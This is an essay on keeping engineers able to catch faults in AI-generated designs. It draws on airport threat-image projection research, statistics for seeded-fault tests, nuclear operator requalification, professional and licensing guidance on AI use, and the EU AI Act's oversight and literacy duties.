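A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately tells her whether the item was a false image. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the false image. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag itself. At many airports, screeners who miss too many false images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

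These scores partly predict how well screeners find real threats. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose score on false images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

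Screeners scored higher on the false images than in the covert tests, so someone who finds 90% of the false weapons probably finds a smaller share of real ones. Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep running covert tests as well, partly because screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no false image.

It is less clear whether the false images improve detection. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, but the screeners may simply have become familiar with the images, and there was no comparison with a similar airport that lacked the system.

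Laboratory evidence is more encouraging. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. Students found it more often when the researchers added displays with known answers and told them afterwards whether they had been right. False alarms stayed rare, but students took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

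In the version closest to the airport system, these extra displays raised the share of all displays containing a T from 10% to 25%. Airports add false images to only a few percent of bags, so the effect there could be much smaller. In a later experiment with two targets, students improved mainly on the target that appeared more often in the extra displays. By analogy, a team that seeds designs only with mixed-up units may get better at finding those but not at finding wrong supports.

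Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to people expecting more targets, not to the feedback itself. Feedback can even do harm. In experiments reviewed by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, people who learned the result of every search became more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because they were repeatedly told that there was nothing to find. A firm should therefore tell engineers how they did on seeded designs, but avoid notifying them every time a real design turns out to be sound.

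Seeding also doesn't replace a second checker. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not raise sensitivity above what two readers achieved.

Unconvincing fakes are another problem. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 false images, and 34% of the images appeared to have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might then learn to spot fakes instead of weapons. An engineering firm would have the same problem if someone changed one stress figure by hand and left the rest of the report unchanged. Putting the fault in the model and rerunning the analysis is better, because every result then reflects the fault.

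### What 20 seeded faults can measure

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 designs with one seeded fault each and finds 14. Her catch rate is 70%, but she might have found more or fewer in another set of 20. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate this uncertainty:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share she found, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

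| Seeded faults | Faults found | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

If an engineer finds 14 of 20 faults one year and ten of 20 the next, her score has fallen from 70% to 50%, but chance could easily explain the drop. A standard exact test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if she found six or fewer in the second year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 70% to 50%, her employer would need about 93 faults in each test. To detect a fall to 60%, it would need about 356.

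Small tests are also poor at ranking reviewers. Buser and colleagues measure this by reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 false images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided screeners missed more than a tenth of them. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

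If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

For a test with 20 faults instead of 100, k is 0.2 and reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.32. If engineers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, roughly two-thirds of the variation in their scores on a 20-fault test would be noise.

The average screener saw 345 false images in half a year. An engineer who reviews 120 designs a year, with faults seeded in 3% of them, would see only three or four. That is too few to measure one person's checking skill, so seeding faults in ordinary work can measure a large team, but individual engineers need separate tests.

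Those tests have to include sound designs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 20 faults. They also tend to overstate how well people review in ordinary work, because people expect faults in a test. Planting a few faults in ordinary work and pooling the results across the team can show how large the overstatement is.

### Keeping seeded faults out of products

A fault seeded in a design file could reach a factory, unlike the false gun at an airport, which exists only on the screen. The safest place for a seeded fault is therefore a copy of an old design that nobody will build again. A firm that also wants to seed faults in current work could adapt the airport procedure as follows.

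Someone outside the review team copies the design, plants the fault in the copy and records it in a private register. The register also holds the copy's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. The original stays in a separate store, which is the only place the factory can receive files from. The release software also blocks any file whose fingerprint is in the register, but this would not be enough alone, because the fingerprint changes if the reviewer corrects even a spelling mistake in the copy.

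When the reviewer gives her verdict, or after two days at most, the system reveals the fault and withdraws the copy. Because the original may contain a real fault, she then reviews it from the beginning, as a screener inspects the bag again. Nobody can sign off the design while the register shows an open test on it. The firm also has to keep seeded copies out of its libraries of reusable parts and its AI training data.

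### How nuclear operators requalify

Reactor operators rarely face a serious emergency, so they can't rely on ordinary work to keep their emergency skills. In the United States, Part 55 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires them to repeat a training programme at least every two years, with a comprehensive written exam, and to pass an operating test every year.

The regulations also require operators to rehearse specific events, some every year, including a loss of reactor coolant and a loss of electrical power, and others every two years. They can use a simulator for anything that can't be done safely in the plant. Listing the required emergencies makes it less likely that someone stays qualified without practising for them, as one of the Air France copilots did.

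To remain active, operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work at least 40 hours under supervision before resuming the role.

An engineering team could copy this combination of regular work, practice for rare events, tests and supervised return to work. It is less certain how much each part contributes, because the rules cover every licensed operator in the country and so there is no obvious comparison group.

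### A sample year for one design team

The programme below is an untested illustration for eight structural engineers who each review 120 AI-generated designs a year.

| Activity | Schedule | Hours a year for each engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Design the main parts of a job without AI, then account for differences from the AI's version | One day every two months | 48 |
| Write down expected results before opening the AI's | Ten minutes per design | 20 |
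| Diagnose a flawed design as a team | Two hours a quarter | 8 |
| Explain a design to a colleague and question one of theirs | Two hours a quarter | 8 |
| Check 12 faulty and 12 sound design extracts without AI | Six hours, twice a year | 12 |
| **Total** | | **96** |

This comes to about 6% of a 1,700-hour working year. The team uses two sets of extracts for the tests. Half the engineers start with one set and half with the other, and they swap after six months so that a difference in difficulty between the sets won't look like a change in the team's skill.

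An engineer who finds six or fewer of the 12 faults checks another 12 within a month. If she has then found 12 or fewer of the 24, she gets 16 hours of retraining, and a colleague checks her designs with her until she passes a new test. The second test protects good engineers from a bad day:

| Engineer's true catch rate | Chance that a round of testing leads to retraining |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
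| 50% | 48% |
| 40% | 80% |

The team acts on three other results. An engineer who rejects four or more of the 12 sound extracts goes through them with a colleague. If the whole team's catch rate falls by 15 points between tests, the team identifies the kinds of fault it missed and practises finding them. If the team finds more than 90% of the faults, someone replaces the easiest faults. As with the nuclear operators, anyone who has done no unaided design for three months completes a practice day before approving designs alone.

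The programme takes 768 hours of the engineers' time a year, plus perhaps another 120 to prepare the faults. At $100 an hour, that costs about $89,000. The team reviews 960 designs a year, about as many as in the earlier example, and five of them are faulty. If the programme raised the team's catch rate from 20% to 60%, it would stop two more faulty designs a year and pay for itself if each missed fault cost more than about $44,000. If it raised the rate by only ten points, the break-even cost of a missed fault would be about $178,000. A team that checks cheap, low-risk brackets might keep only the written predictions and the tests, which take each engineer 32 hours a year.

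## Who must ensure that engineers stay competent?

A firm may decide that a programme like this costs more than it saves, but when a building fails, other people bear much of the harm. Licensing boards and professional bodies exist partly for that reason. They make an individual engineer answerable for each design, but they ask much less about how she stays competent to judge designs.

### What an engineer's signature means

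In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, who put a seal on the drawings they take responsibility for. By sealing a drawing, an engineer asserts that they are competent in that kind of work and were in "responsible charge" of it, but doesn't guarantee that the design is free of faults. NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, defines responsible charge in its model law as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) goes further in *Responsible Charge*, which states that the engineer has to take part from conception to completion and that reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

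Suppose an AI designs the 8 m beam from the earlier example. An engineer who decides how the ends are supported, sets the loads and challenges the AI's first result can fairly claim responsible charge. An engineer who only checks the finished drawings can't, even if her check is more thorough.

The rule therefore keeps engineers involved in design but doesn't require them to do it themselves. Oregon's legal definition, in *Responsible Charge* (Oregon Administrative Rules), lists activities such as choosing methods, setting quality controls, reviewing calculations and correcting errors, all of which an engineer could do for years without sizing a beam.

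In Britain, the law lets people do most design work without the professional title of Chartered Engineer. CIBSE (2026), the institution for building services engineers, explains that professional institutions assess applicants for the title against defined competency criteria. A chartered engineer's approval therefore means that she finds the design acceptable and that her peers judged her competent when she applied for the title.

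Chartered engineers also commit to keeping their knowledge up to date. A working group at the Engineering Council, which oversees the title, suggested using this commitment to cover AI by emphasising proficiency in emerging technologies. An engineer could meet that expectation by learning new AI tools and still lose the ability to work without them.

### What professional bodies ask of engineers who use AI

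NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* is an ethics ruling on an environmental engineer whose mentor had retired. Without the mentor to review the work, the engineer used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report carefully but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features.

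NSPE's ethics board ruled that using AI for the plans was acceptable in itself, but the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing them. It said AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's. The board considered the engineer competent, so it treated the failure as a lack of diligence. It didn't ask for any practice without AI. However, more diligence wouldn't help an engineer who checks every page but can no longer recognise a fault.

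The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) asks for even less. Its *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that AI can't be accountable and can't replace an engineer's training, experience and judgement, but gives no advice on how to maintain them. An ASCE article (2025) warns that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) advises against using AI on a project unless the engineer already has "established competence through education or experience". This should stop a road engineer from using a chatbot to design a floating foundation. It does little about a veteran whose skill has faded, because she still has the education and experience.

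In July 2026, Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, published *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*. In it, Cortis, Edman and colleagues stress that an engineer's responsibility is personal and that engineers should approve only work they understand well enough to justify. They want stricter controls where the risks are greater. A basic review is enough if AI only tidies the wording of a report, but someone independent should review the work if AI influences a safety-critical design. Their advice on maintaining competence is mostly about understanding AI tools and their limits, and they don't recommend practice without AI.

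Of the four professional bodies, only the Institution of Structural Engineers asks engineers to work without AI, and it asks this only of beginners. Its *Implementing AI in structural engineering* warns that firms may deskill young engineers by giving AI the tasks that graduates used to do. It recommends withholding these tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process. This mainly protects against never-skilling, where engineers don't learn the skill in the first place. For everyone else, it recommends training in AI and having a senior engineer review AI designs, a check that depends on senior engineers keeping their own skills.

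The strictest wording is from a licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors. Under its 2025 AI guidelines, an engineer who uses AI must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". For the beam, this means being able to calculate the 160 kNm by hand or with ordinary software.

The rule's meaning is less clear for the floating wind foundation, because nobody could repeat the AI's whole search for a good design by hand. If the engineer only has to repeat the final analysis with ordinary software, she can comply, but she may also repeat a wrong assumption. The guidelines don't specify how often she should practise or how she could prove she is still capable. An engineer who last designed a frame ten years ago may sincerely believe she could do it again, even if she can't.

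PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, also gives employers duties. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) tells firms to approve particular AI tools, audit them and train the engineers who use them. Engineers must verify AI designs independently, "using traditional methods or professional judgment". An engineer can therefore rely on judgement alone, which is quicker than a hand calculation but gives her less practice.

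### Engineers without a licence

Most chip and software engineers never put a professional engineer's seal on their work. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* explains that exemptions in state laws leave some engineers and organisations outside the licensing system. NSPE wants to abolish these exemptions, but while they remain, these engineers' employers set the standard of competence.

Employers have some reason to keep their engineers competent, since remaking a faulty chip can cost millions of dollars. Product law adds another reason. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving negligence. But such laws set no standard for the person who approves the product, so a company can meet its obligations through testing, insurance and recalls without employing engineers who can find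 faults in a design.

Another proposal is to license the people who build the AI. Sharma (2025) argues for this in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, partly because lawsuits against technology companies have had little success. NSPE takes a similar position on anyone who designs, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety. Such licences might reduce the number of faulty designs AI produces, but licensing would have to include repeated tests of checking to keep checkers skilled.

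### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the people who oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or require practice without AI.

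These duties probably don't cover most of the design work in the earlier examples. An AI system can be high-risk through a use listed in the Act, such as serving as a safety component in the running of a water or electricity supply, or as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definition of a safety component, which covers parts that prevent or reduce risks to people or property and parts whose failure endangers them. An AI that controls a lift's brakes could qualify, but one that sizes a beam normally would not, because it never becomes part of the building.

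The Act may apply more clearly to AI that tests engineers than to AI that designs beams. Its 2024 list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates workers' performance, so a firm that uses AI to score how well its engineers find seeded faults might need a competent person to oversee the scoring.

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments postponed the high-risk duties but kept a weaker form of the AI literacy duty in force.

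| Duty | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Already in force, now weaker |

The Omnibus also changed which law covers AI in machines. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, it moved machinery into the group of products that have their own sector rules. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to that group, and the articles on human oversight do not. A mechanical engineer who works on an AI safety system for an industrial press will therefore have to look to machinery law.

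For the other regulated products, the European Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where a product's own law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. It can limit the duty to design systems for human oversight, but not the duty to assign competent overseers.

The AI literacy duty covers AI in general, so it applies to a firm that designs beams with AI. Originally, the firm had to do its best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission proposed to drop this direct duty and have governments encourage literacy instead, but the European Parliament resisted. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that under the compromise, employers must still take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain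 level.

Even the original duty would have done little for engineers' ability to check designs. A course can teach an engineer that language models invent equations without teaching her how to tell whether a bolted connection lets the end of a beam rotate. The physicians who reasoned less accurately after seeing wrong AI suggestions had all taken 20 hours of AI literacy training.

### Does naming a responsible engineer improve the check?

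Nearly all these rules rely on a named person who is responsible for the design. A sceptic could object that this only settles whom to blame. The Finnish accountants were legally responsible for their tax reports but submitted them without examining them. The engineer in NSPE's case was responsible for the plans, but the client found the faults. An employer can also give an engineer ten times as many designs to approve without giving her more time, and she will still be responsible for all of them.

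Rough numbers support the sceptic. Suppose an engineer approves 120 designs a year, and one in 200 is faulty. If she skims them and catches 20% of the faults, she misses about one every two years. If only one missed fault in ten ever comes to light, she will face blame about once in 21 years. If she works carefully and catches 60%, she will face it about once in 42 years. Either way, she may well retire before anyone blames her, so the threat of blame gives her little reason to spend more time on each design.

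A licensed engineer who is responsible for a design can be blamed if it fails, but she can also refuse to seal it. If her employer allows an hour for a check that needs a day, the rules on responsible charge give her a professional reason to refuse. Her refusal has less effect if the employer can easily find someone else who will sign.

Regulators can also judge how an engineer checked a design, whether or not it failed. PEGNL requires engineers to record which AI tools they used and how they validated the results. Under its guideline, the complaints committee considers these records when handling complaints, which often come only after something has gone wrong. If a regulator inspected a few files at random each year, it could catch careless checking long before a building cracked.

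An engineer should still have to sign, though the sceptic is right that a signature alone gives little assurance. The responsible engineer needs enough time, the authority to refuse and an employer who shares the duty. She also needs to be tested, because records can show whether she did the calculations but not whether she would have recognised a fault.

None of these bodies requires licensed engineers to prove again that they can find faults, whereas nuclear operators must keep proving that they can run a reactor. When engineers renew their licences, a licensing board could require them to pass a test with faults planted in the designs. Large firms could prepare their own tests, but an engineer who works alone can't plant faults for herself to find. A professional body would have to supply the test designs, keep them secret and replace them as AI systems begin to make different mistakes.
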